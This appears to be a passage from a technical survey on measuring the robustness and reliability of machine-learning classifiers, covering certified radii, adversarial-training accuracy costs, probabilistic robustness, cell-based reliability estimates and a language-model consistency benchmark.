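A certificate covers one input, under one measure of distance, out to one radius. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Changing all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount moves it about 55 times that amount in Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per value. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per value guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, or 0.03, because an attacker could put any larger change into a single value and exceed the per-value limit.

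Some harmless changes far exceed both. Consider a CIFAR-10 picture that is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black. That changes 96 color values by the full range, so the picture moves a distance of √96, or about 9.8, which is more than eight times the radius of 1.16.

A certified answer can still be wrong. To certify correctness, the program would need the true label at the moment of use, and Brau and colleagues say that no current method comes close to providing it.

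A large average radius also doesn't protect every new input. Jung and Szyller repeated their experiment on deliberately mislabeled images with two certified methods. With smoothing, the mean certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for the mislabeled ones. The other method, CROWN-IBP, tracks the range of values each part of a network can take as the input varies across the ball. It gave about 4.6% of the mislabeled images a radius of zero. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, but some images had radii so small that the proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

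The software that computes a certificate can contain mistakes even when the underlying proof is sound. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, yet adversarial examples within that distance were common. A more general danger is that a standard routine for estimating L approaches the true value from below. If it stops at half that value, the program reports a radius twice as large as the true L justifies.

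### Does instability somewhere undermine every certificate?

Izza and Marques-Silva have a more basic objection to local guarantees. Because no useful classifier is stable everywhere, they conclude that when a tool finds a classifier locally robust by checking sampled inputs, the result must be wrong.

Their own example shows that this goes too far. A classifier learns from three examples of class 0, at 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and two of class 1, at 0.7 and 1, and it switches labels at about 0.695. At the switching point itself, it is unstable for every ε, as the proof requires. At 1, it is stable for every ε up to 0.305. A certificate covers only the ball around one input, so an unstable point outside that ball does not refute it.

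The proof does refute the claim that a whole classifier is stable because the inputs in a test set have been certified. Izza and Marques-Silva also address the objection that only realistic inputs matter, arguing that an estimated distribution may be wrong and that an unlikely input can still occur. Both points are correct and weaken any prediction about future inputs, but the certificate for an input that has already arrived is unaffected.

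A classifier can also reduce the problem by declining to answer near its boundaries. GloRo adds an output, "abstain", which the classifier returns whenever the gap between the top two scores is too small to certify radius ε. On the line of cats and dogs, with ε = 0.05, such a classifier could abstain between 0.45 and 0.55. Its output would still switch from "cat" to "abstain" at 0.45, as the proof requires, but no change of 0.05 could turn "cat" into "dog". In the original example, no input in use lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the classifier would never abstain.

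### How much accuracy stability costs

Jung and Szyller trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with several methods designed to make it resist changes of up to 8/255. Two of these methods, TRADES and MART, are variants of adversarial training. TRADES explicitly balances accuracy against stability, and MART gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Adversarial accuracy |
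|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.22% | 49.43% |
| TRADES | 82.29% | 50.83% |
| MART | 81.91% | 52.99% |
| CROWN-IBP (certified) | 35.94% | 25.82% |

With ordinary training, networks of this kind classify about 95% of clean images correctly, so certification at this radius reduced accuracy far more than adversarial training did. Randomized smoothing classified 74.41% of clean images correctly, but its mean certified radius was only 0.455 in Euclidean distance, while changing every color value by 8/255 moves an image by 1.74.

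Larger networks lose much less accuracy. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks under a standard set of attacks. Its leading CIFAR-10 network from 2023 classified 93.27% of clean images correctly, and 71.07% under attacks of up to 8/255. The best ordinary networks get more than 99% of clean images right but almost none under such attacks. By the break-even formula, the defended network is more accurate overall once such attacks make up about 7.5% of inputs.

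Progress since then has been slow and has taken a lot of computation. In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues give 74% as the highest adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. The developers who reached it used 300 million computer-generated training images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimated from the trend that scores would level off at about 90%, and that reaching 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

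Certified accuracy is lower even for much smaller changes. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) reports that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is harder. In Jung and Szyller's tests, ResNet-18 with adversarial training got 41.60% of clean images right and 18.54% under attack. Without adversarial training, ResNet-18 gets about 70% of clean images right, and the best networks get about 90%. Hu and colleagues improved certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

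### Whether the classes leave enough room

Some loss of accuracy would be unavoidable if images of different classes were so close together that their norm balls overlapped. To check for this, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, using the largest difference in any color value as the distance.

| Image collection | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
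|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two collections. The ratios of about 3 to 7 in the first three rows apply to the whole gap between classes, 2r, so r is about 1.5 to 3.7 times the usual radius. Balls of radius ε stay separate as long as the gap is larger than 2ε, which is true in every row.

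Such a gap allows a perfect classifier, which chooses whichever class has the member closest to the input. A picture of a cat is at distance zero from the cats and at least 2r from every dog. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from a cat and still more than r from every dog, so the label stays the same.

But building this classifier would require every possible image of a cat or dog, and real training provides only a sample. In the same paper's experiments, the most stable networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap and improved both clean and adversarial accuracy for two of the methods. The researchers concluded that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy and the data do not make it inevitable.

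In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert warn that a stable classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn. They construct tasks in which 100% adversarial accuracy is possible. An accurate classifier is also easy to find, because the sign of each input's last number always gives the label. If a small perturbation can reverse that sign, a stable classifier must use the other numbers to determine the label. Thirty other numbers with two settings each have about a billion combinations. If the rule linking combinations to labels is arbitrary, training on some combinations doesn't help predict the labels of the rest.

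Photographs are not arbitrary in this way, and people recognize them despite small changes. But stability seems to need a lot of data. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. If that trend continued, raising it by 20 percentage points would take about 16 times as much data.

Zhang and Sun argue that the classes do overlap. They start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class. For example, a picture may show either a cat or the back of a dog. Requiring local correctness raises this minimum error, because a classifier cannot be locally correct at inputs close to an ambiguous one either.

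One test of the idea used artificial points that form two half-moons, where the true distribution is known. The best possible accuracy on clean points was 91.46%, but the calculated limit on certified accuracy was 85.72%, so some loss is unavoidable when classes overlap. A network came close to the limit, with 84.24%.

Zhang and Sun calculated a limit of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, which is hard to accept. The best network in the October 2026 review classified 74% of images correctly under much larger changes, and its score cannot be lower under smaller ones. Attacks sometimes miss errors, but they would have to have missed a great many for the limit to hold. The calculation also relies on an estimate of how probable every possible picture is, made by spreading probability around each known picture. No available collection is large enough to make such an estimate reliable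 in 3,072 dimensions, and the spreading can make separate classes overlap.

Zhang and Sun reply to the measurements of separation by pointing out that photographs lose information. When people relabeled CIFAR-10, they gave conflicting labels to more than a third of the pictures, but a single careless answer is enough to create a conflict. Ordinary networks match more than 99% of the test labels, so probably far fewer than a third of the pictures are truly ambiguous.

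### Networks that miss real changes

Even if the images in a collection are well separated, a small change to one may turn it into an image of something else. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to alter 10,000 training images just enough to change their class, producing 200,000 altered images. Adversarially trained networks were more likely to misclassify an original image if its altered versions were close to it. This distance explained 39% of the variation in one network's confidence on CIFAR-10 and 24% on images of house numbers.

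Ordinary networks usually assigned the altered images to their new class, while adversarially trained networks often assigned them to the original class. On images of house numbers, adversarial training failed altogether at Euclidean radii of 0.5 or more. Many of the altered images were at a distance of about 1 from their originals, so balls of radius 0.5 around the two would touch.

These results suggest that adversarial training makes networks ignore some meaningful changes. But Yeats and colleagues checked the alterations mainly by testing whether an ordinary network recognized the new class. Since ordinary networks also respond to patterns people cannot see, some of the altered images may still have looked like the old class to a person. The study covers one network design and two image collections.

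*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used human labelers instead. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program looked for a similar image of a different digit and altered the original to resemble it, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images. At least 70% of the labelers agreed on a digit other than the original for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

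The researchers gave the same images to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labelers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the labelers 12% of the time. The proof of stability was sound, but the network was often wrong because the true label changed within the ball, contrary to the usual assumption.

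An ordinary network matched the new label on 51% of the program's images that people had relabeled, while an adversarially trained one matched it on 16%. Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training helped, but the networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

A radius of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform gray picture, so no classifier could be right about two different digits and stable around both. Even 0.4 is more than half the smallest gap between digits, so the separation theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply at 0.3, yet people still saw a new digit in 21% of the program's images. The theorem still holds because it covers only the images that the data distribution can produce, and the altered digits lie between those images, where the collection has no examples.

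If such digits never occur in use, misreading them does not affect reliability. They are harder to dismiss for people who require correct answers even on inputs that may never occur, because a model guaranteed to be stable here is also guaranteed to misread them.

Photographs have the same problem at large enough radii. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple by moving the image a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network that is stable at that radius would give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch, while an unstable one might be fooled by an imperceptible change. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always matches human labels is as hard as classification, because a program with such a measure could label any picture correctly by finding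 the nearest labeled example.

On CIFAR-10, other researchers have reliably fooled people with changes of 25/255, about three times the usual radius of 8/255. At the usual radius, changes probably seldom alter what an image shows, so such cases are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 74% accuracy under attack and more than 99% on clean images. Better training and more data could probably recover much of the lost accuracy. At radii where people start to see something else, further training for stability would only make a network more consistently wrong.

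## Measures between the average and the worst case

A guarantee of local stability fails if a single point in the ball around an input gets a different label, even if no camera would ever produce that point. Reliability does not depend on the ball. Several measures between the two test a system close to its actual inputs but allow some errors there.

### Tolerating rare failures near an input

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a system still handles an input correctly after a random perturbation. For an input x with true label c(x), it is

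PR(x) = P[f(x + δ) = c(x)]

Here δ is a perturbation drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses, usually one confined to a norm ball. The evaluator also sets a tolerance ρ and counts x as robust if PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.01, x still counts as robust when up to 1% of perturbations cause errors. If ρ is zero, errors must have probability zero, which is almost the same as requiring local correctness.

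Random perturbations can come from a noisy sensor. They can also come from unsophisticated attackers who try random changes until one works, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2026).

The four classifiers on the line show what the tolerance does. Suppose each perturbation is equally likely to be any number between −0.05 and 0.05. A pinhole is 0.0001 wide and the ball is 0.1 wide, so a perturbed input lands in a pinhole about one time in a thousand.

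| Classifier | Robust inputs at ρ = 0 | Robust inputs at ρ = 0.01% | Robust inputs at ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Threshold with pinholes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always "dog" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "dog" with pinholes | 0% | 0% | 50% |

At a tolerance of 1%, the pinholes no longer count against the pinhole classifier, which addresses the complaint that adversarial accuracy scores it zero for errors its users would hardly notice. The always-"dog" classifier still fails on every cat because the definition compares the output with the true label.

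The measure can count an input inside a pinhole as robust even though the classifier gets it wrong. For example, the classifier misclassifies a cat at exactly 0.15 but classifies 99.9% of the perturbed versions correctly, so the input counts as robust at a tolerance of 1%. Evaluators therefore also need to report ordinary accuracy.

Averaging PR(x) over all real inputs gives the reliability the system would have if every input arrived with random noise added. If that noise matches what the sensors actually add, the average is 1 − λ for the noisy inputs. The tolerance ρ adds information that the average lacks. An average of 99% could mean that every input fails 1% of the time, or that 1% of inputs fail every time, in which case a patient whose scan is among them gets no help from repeating it. With ρ set at 2%, all inputs are robust in the first case and 99% are in the second.

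Probabilistic robustness is also much easier to measure than λ. An evaluator can test thousands of perturbed copies of one input without labeling them, provided the true label is constant across the ball.

For very rare errors, evaluators can use multilevel splitting, which Wang and colleagues trace to the first formal study of probabilistic robustness, in 2019. The method breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose one perturbation in ten reduces the correct class's lead below a first threshold, one in ten of those reduces it below a second, and so on until the lead disappears at the sixth. The probability of an error is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the evaluator needs only enough samples to estimate each one-in-ten probability. The method works well if the lead shrinks gradually on the way to an error, but it can miss an isolated error if nearby perturbations barely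 reduce the lead.

None of this protects against an attacker who can calculate where the errors are, so Goodfellow's security argument applies to probabilistic robustness in full.

Raising probabilistic robustness has one indirect benefit for security. In randomized smoothing, pA is the share of noisy copies of an input that receive the winning label. When that label is correct, pA is the original classifier's probabilistic robustness in Gaussian noise, and raising it enlarges the radius the method can certify.

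### Training for most perturbations instead of all

In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them, hoping to keep more accuracy than adversarial training does. In outline, their method draws many random perturbations of an image, calculates the network's loss on each, and adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of them. This average is a statistic from finance called conditional value at risk.

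Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and one of 1,000 perturbations drawn causes an error. The average loss is 0.001 and the worst loss is 1. The average over the worst 1% of perturbations, which is ten of them, is 0.1. Over the worst 0.1%, which is only the one that causes the error, it is 1. Reducing the share from 100% to 0.1% therefore moves training from minimizing the average loss to minimizing the worst loss among the perturbations drawn.

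This statistic is stricter than the tolerance. One error in 1,000 is well within a tolerance of 1%, but it still produces a loss of 0.1, which training then works to reduce. The statistic is therefore a cautious substitute for a rule that is hard to optimize directly, because a count of failures doesn't show which way to adjust the network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared this method with other existing ones. They trained 229 networks of 10 designs on seven image collections, using 13 methods, six of which were forms of adversarial training. The methods aimed at probabilistic robustness included Robey and colleagues' method and simple training on noisy images.

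In most cases, adversarial training produced better probabilistic robustness and adversarial accuracy than methods designed for probabilistic robustness, with little or no extra training time. Training for random perturbations gave much less protection against the worst one. But adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images, and their performance dropped more from training images to new ones.

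The noise-distance formula suggests a reason for this asymmetry. If a network with a flat boundary gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, moving the boundary twice as far away reduces that to fewer than two in a million. A method that pushes the nearest error away therefore removes nearly all the random errors too. To double the distance by reducing random errors, a method has to make them thousands of times rarer, and its random samples will contain almost no errors to learn from long before it gets there.

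The benefit of adversarial training may not extend to perturbations outside the ball. Probabilistic robustness, as Zhang and colleagues define it, covers only perturbations inside the ball. Gaussian noise can fall outside it, and the adversarially trained digit network that Ford and colleagues tested did worse under such noise than an ordinary network.

Lower clean accuracy also tends to reduce accuracy in noise, because a network that misclassifies a clean picture will usually misclassify noisy copies of it. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 95% of clean pictures correctly, along with 99% of the noisy copies of those it gets right. For an adversarially trained network, the figures are 87% and 99.99%. If both networks fail on noisy copies of the pictures they get wrong, the ordinary network is right on about 94% of noisy pictures and the adversarially trained one on about 87%. The adversarially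 trained network is far more stable on the pictures it gets right, but the ordinary one is still the better choice for a user with a noisy camera.

A newer method is meant to combine the two approaches. Like adversarial training, it searches for adversarial examples, but it looks for the one surrounded by the largest region of errors. Training on that example should remove more of the errors that random perturbations would cause. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method has the advantages of both approaches, but training takes longer.

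### When nobody knows the perturbation distribution

A probabilistic robustness of 99.9% means little unless the evaluator specifies the distribution of perturbations. Most studies use uniform or Gaussian noise, but Wang and colleagues note that these were meant only as illustrations. Evaluators should justify a distribution for each application, which Wang and colleagues consider often infeasible. For example, noise in a photograph may be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on how fast an object is moving.

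Their answer is to choose a set of distributions instead of one. The non-parametric version of the measure is the lowest probability of a correct answer under any distribution ω in the set P:

min P[f(x + δ) = c(x)], with δ drawn from ω, over all ω in P

Averaged over inputs, the measure is provably never higher than ordinary probabilistic robustness under any distribution in the set, and never lower than adversarial accuracy for the same ball. It equals adversarial accuracy if the set contains every possible distribution, because for each input the set then includes one that always produces the worst perturbation in the ball.

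The pinhole classifier shows how much the measure depends on the set P. If P contains every uniform distribution over an interval inside the ball with at least a certain width, the least favorable distribution is uniform over the narrowest allowed interval that covers a pinhole.

| Minimum width of the interval | Lowest probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (the whole ball) | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 99% |
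| 0.001 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 0% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so an evaluator who cannot say how concentrated the noise may be can justify any score from 99.9% to 0%.

It also matters whether the noise may depend on the input. Wang and colleagues prove that allowing this can only lower the score. For the pinhole classifier, if the noise must come from the same distribution for every input, the average score cannot fall below 99.9%, because even a distribution that always adds the same number, such as 0.03, puts only one in a thousand inputs in a pinhole. If the shift can be different for each input, it can move every input into a pinhole, and the score falls to zero.

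Ordinary sensor noise may depend on how dark a picture is, but not on where a particular network makes mistakes. This is a good reason to restrict how far the noise can adapt to each picture. Real networks would benefit less from this restriction than the pinhole classifier does, because a single perturbation can fool an image network on most pictures. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published such perturbations in 2017.

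Wang and colleagues estimated the measure for image networks with a program that generates noise from a mixture of bell curves. The program enlarges the noise to the size of the picture and keeps the change within the allowed ball. A small neural network can adapt the mixture to each picture. The program then adjusts the mixture to make the correct class's lead over the others as small as possible on average. On three image collections and four network designs, this method gave lower scores than commonly used noise distributions.

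Wang and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and it is more cautious than assuming Gaussian noise. However, their search can miss the least favorable distribution, just as an attack can miss the nearest error, and a mixture of a limited number of Gaussians cannot represent every distribution. The measured score is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and a better search might find a lower score.

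The program learns its noise distribution from the pictures and the network's weaknesses, not from recordings of real noise. Whether the result resembles anything a camera could produce depends on the limits the evaluator sets. The evaluator therefore chooses a set of allowed distributions instead of a single one. This is often easier, because an engineer may know that a sensor's noise stays below some level without knowing its exact shape. The method does not settle the dispute, because people who fear attackers will want a larger set than people who trust the operational distribution.

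For some kinds of noise, engineers can measure the distribution. Photographing a motionless scene a thousand times gives a thousand samples of a camera's noise, all with the same true label. Rain, dirt and wear are harder to sample, and they may change a picture by far more than the usual radius. Researchers have extended probabilistic robustness to color shifts and geometric changes, but someone still has to specify how often each change occurs.

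### Adding up local tests according to use

Probabilistic robustness can also serve as a step toward estimating λ. Zhao and colleagues divide the input space into cells, each small enough to contain only one true label, and test each cell separately. Let λᵢ be the error rate on inputs that fall in cell i, and Opᵢ the probability that the next input in use falls there. The total unreliability is then

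λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

This is the integral for λ, split into pieces. One known label again applies to a whole cell, so a computer can test the cell without anyone checking the answers.

Suppose there are only three cells:

| Cell | Probability of use | Error rate in the cell | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.00006 |

The total is 0.00186. The classifier gets most inputs in C wrong, but C contributes only about 3% of the errors in use. Halving the error rate in A would prevent about fifteen times as many errors as fixing C completely. A tester also doesn't need to know much about C, since λ would be only 0.0019 even if the classifier got every input in C wrong.

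A change in use can reverse these priorities. If one input in a hundred moves from A to C, λ rises to 0.0078, more than four times its original value. The tester can calculate this without retesting the classifier, because the error rates within the cells stay the same and only the weights change. The tester could not make this forecast from adversarial accuracy or a single measured value of λ. The forecast assumes that inputs are spread within each cell as before, so an attacker who aims at the errors inside A would invalidate the figure of 0.002.

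A tester can also use the method to calculate separate totals for different kinds of error. In Zhao and colleagues' traffic light example, reading a red light as green is dangerous, while reading a green one as red mostly causes delay.

Their worked case is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signaling systems. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the classifier has to assign it the right label. Zhao and colleagues proceeded as follows:

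1. They found the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, which was 0.004013, and divided the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004.
2. They estimated the probability of each cell by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the curves up.
3. They gave each cell the label of the data points in it. If a cell had none, they used the classifier's own most common answer for random points there. If a cell contained points with different labels, they assumed that the classifier was always wrong there.
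4. They ran the classifier on random points in each cell to estimate its error rate.
5. They added up the results and calculated an upper limit on λ, using the uncertainty in both the error rates and the probabilities.

For 95% confidence, the upper limit is the estimate of λ plus 1.645 times its standard deviation. This assumes that the errors in all these estimates are independent.

The weakest part of the procedure is its treatment of empty cells. If the classifier gives most of an empty cell the same wrong label, its majority vote assigns that label to the cell, and the test counts those mistakes as correct answers. The always-"dog" classifier would get a perfect score in every empty cell. Zhao and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. That makes the majority right when there are two classes, but with ten, a classifier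 could be right 20% of the time, twice as often as a random guesser, and a wrong label could still get the most votes.

The estimated probabilities are also quite coarse. The bell curves had a width of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so neighboring cells always got nearly the same weight. If real inputs were concentrated in a few cells, the estimate would mostly fail to show this.

### Why photographs do not fit into cells

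A square needs 62,500 cells, but a photograph has thousands of dimensions and needs far more. The smallest gap between classes in the CIFAR-10 training pictures is 0.212, so a cell could have sides of about 0.2. That gives five intervals for each of 3,072 color values, or 5³⁰⁷² cells, a number with 2,148 digits. CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 pictures, so almost all the cells would be empty, and their labels would come from the network under test.

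New photographs would land in empty cells, even though most empty cells would never matter because they contain patterns that no camera produces. The chance that the next input falls in an empty cell is roughly the share of past inputs that were alone in their cells, according to a standard estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. For photographs, that share would be close to 100%. Even two pictures of the same scene would almost certainly fall in different cells, because changing every color value by one brightness step would push some of the 3,072 values across the edge of an interval.

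Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of labeled data and the number of cells make such systems inherently difficult to assess, and they describe their own solutions as preliminary. Their estimate of how likely each cell is would also be hard to trust, for the same reason that Zhang and Sun's limit for CIFAR-10 is hard to believe.

One way to reduce the number of cells is to describe each picture by a few numbers and divide that smaller space into cells. Salvatore and colleagues found that the real photographs of a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 dimensions. Ten numbers with five intervals each would give about 10 million cells, which a computer can manage. But a short description leaves out fine detail, and many of the errors near photographs depend on that detail. The network could give different labels to two pictures with the same ten numbers, so the tester would also need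 to sample the missing detail, and would again have to decide which perturbations are likely.

For systems with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a speed and a distance, the method gives both sides much of what they want, because it examines regions that ordinary tests might miss and weights them by how often inputs fall there in use. For photographs, it is more useful for specifying what evidence a reliability claim would need than for collecting that evidence.

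### Consistency on variants of the same question

People who use a language model may repeat a question, reword it or show the model a similar picture, but they rarely add pixel noise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models stay correct under changes like these. Most people find its questions easy, unlike those in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test of expert knowledge that its name refers to. For example, one question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

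The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 of the families include images and 57 are text only.

Unlike the image classifiers, language models usually generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Kelly and colleagues therefore look at repeated tries as well as variants. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that a model passes a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four tries, for 16 right answers in total.

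The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%. When every answer in a family had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best. The weakest of the 18 passed 18.6% of families.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because 16 correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. If a model gets 97% of answers right and its errors are independent, it will pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The top five did much better than that, so their errors must cluster. If a model always gave the same result when a prompt was repeated, only the four prompts would count, and independent errors among them would give a pass rate of 88.5% (0.97⁴), which is close to the measured 85.8%.

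The clustering also shows up in the number of errors per family. At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.48 errors in 16 answers. If it fails 14.2% of families, each failed family averages about 3.4 errors. If errors were independent, they would be spread over 39% of families, with about 1.2 in each. So the top models are fully consistent on most of these questions and make repeated errors on a few. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.8% of single tries right, the same calculation gives about 4.6 errors in each failed family.

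Single-try accuracy does not show this pattern, much as an average of PR(x) does not show whether failures are concentrated around a few inputs. The pattern matters to anyone who builds a model into an automatic process. If errors were independent, a 23-step process with 97% accuracy at each step would finish without a mistake less than half the time. If errors were clustered, some processes would nearly always work and others nearly always fail, so repeated trials of the particular process are more informative than the model's average score.

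Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Variants of this kind avoid some of the trouble with norm balls. A new layout can be very far from the old one in pixels and still pose the same problem to a person. The right answer may also change between variants, for example when the number of mugs in a picture changes. A model that ignored the change, like the certified digit network that Tramèr and colleagues tested, would fail.

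However, the score is not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Typical questions are probably easier for the models, so an office using GPT-6.2 Astra should not expect it to be inconsistent on 7.6% of its tasks. Future versions of the exam may be even less typical, because Google is offering prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong.

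People also get some of the questions wrong. Faisal reports that human raters answered 90.8% correctly on a single attempt, which is below the top models' single-attempt scores. Because the raters' figure covers only one attempt, it doesn't measure how consistent people would be over a whole family.

Four variants are a tiny sample of the ways to ask a question, and nobody searched for the worst one, so passing them gives no local guarantee. A model could pass all 16 tries and fail on a fifth variant. Adding variants or tries can only lower a model's score, so the 85.8% measures consistency only for these families at this number of tries. The people who write the variants also decide what counts as a small change, and a family that varies the lighting in a picture may expose different errors from one that varies the objects.
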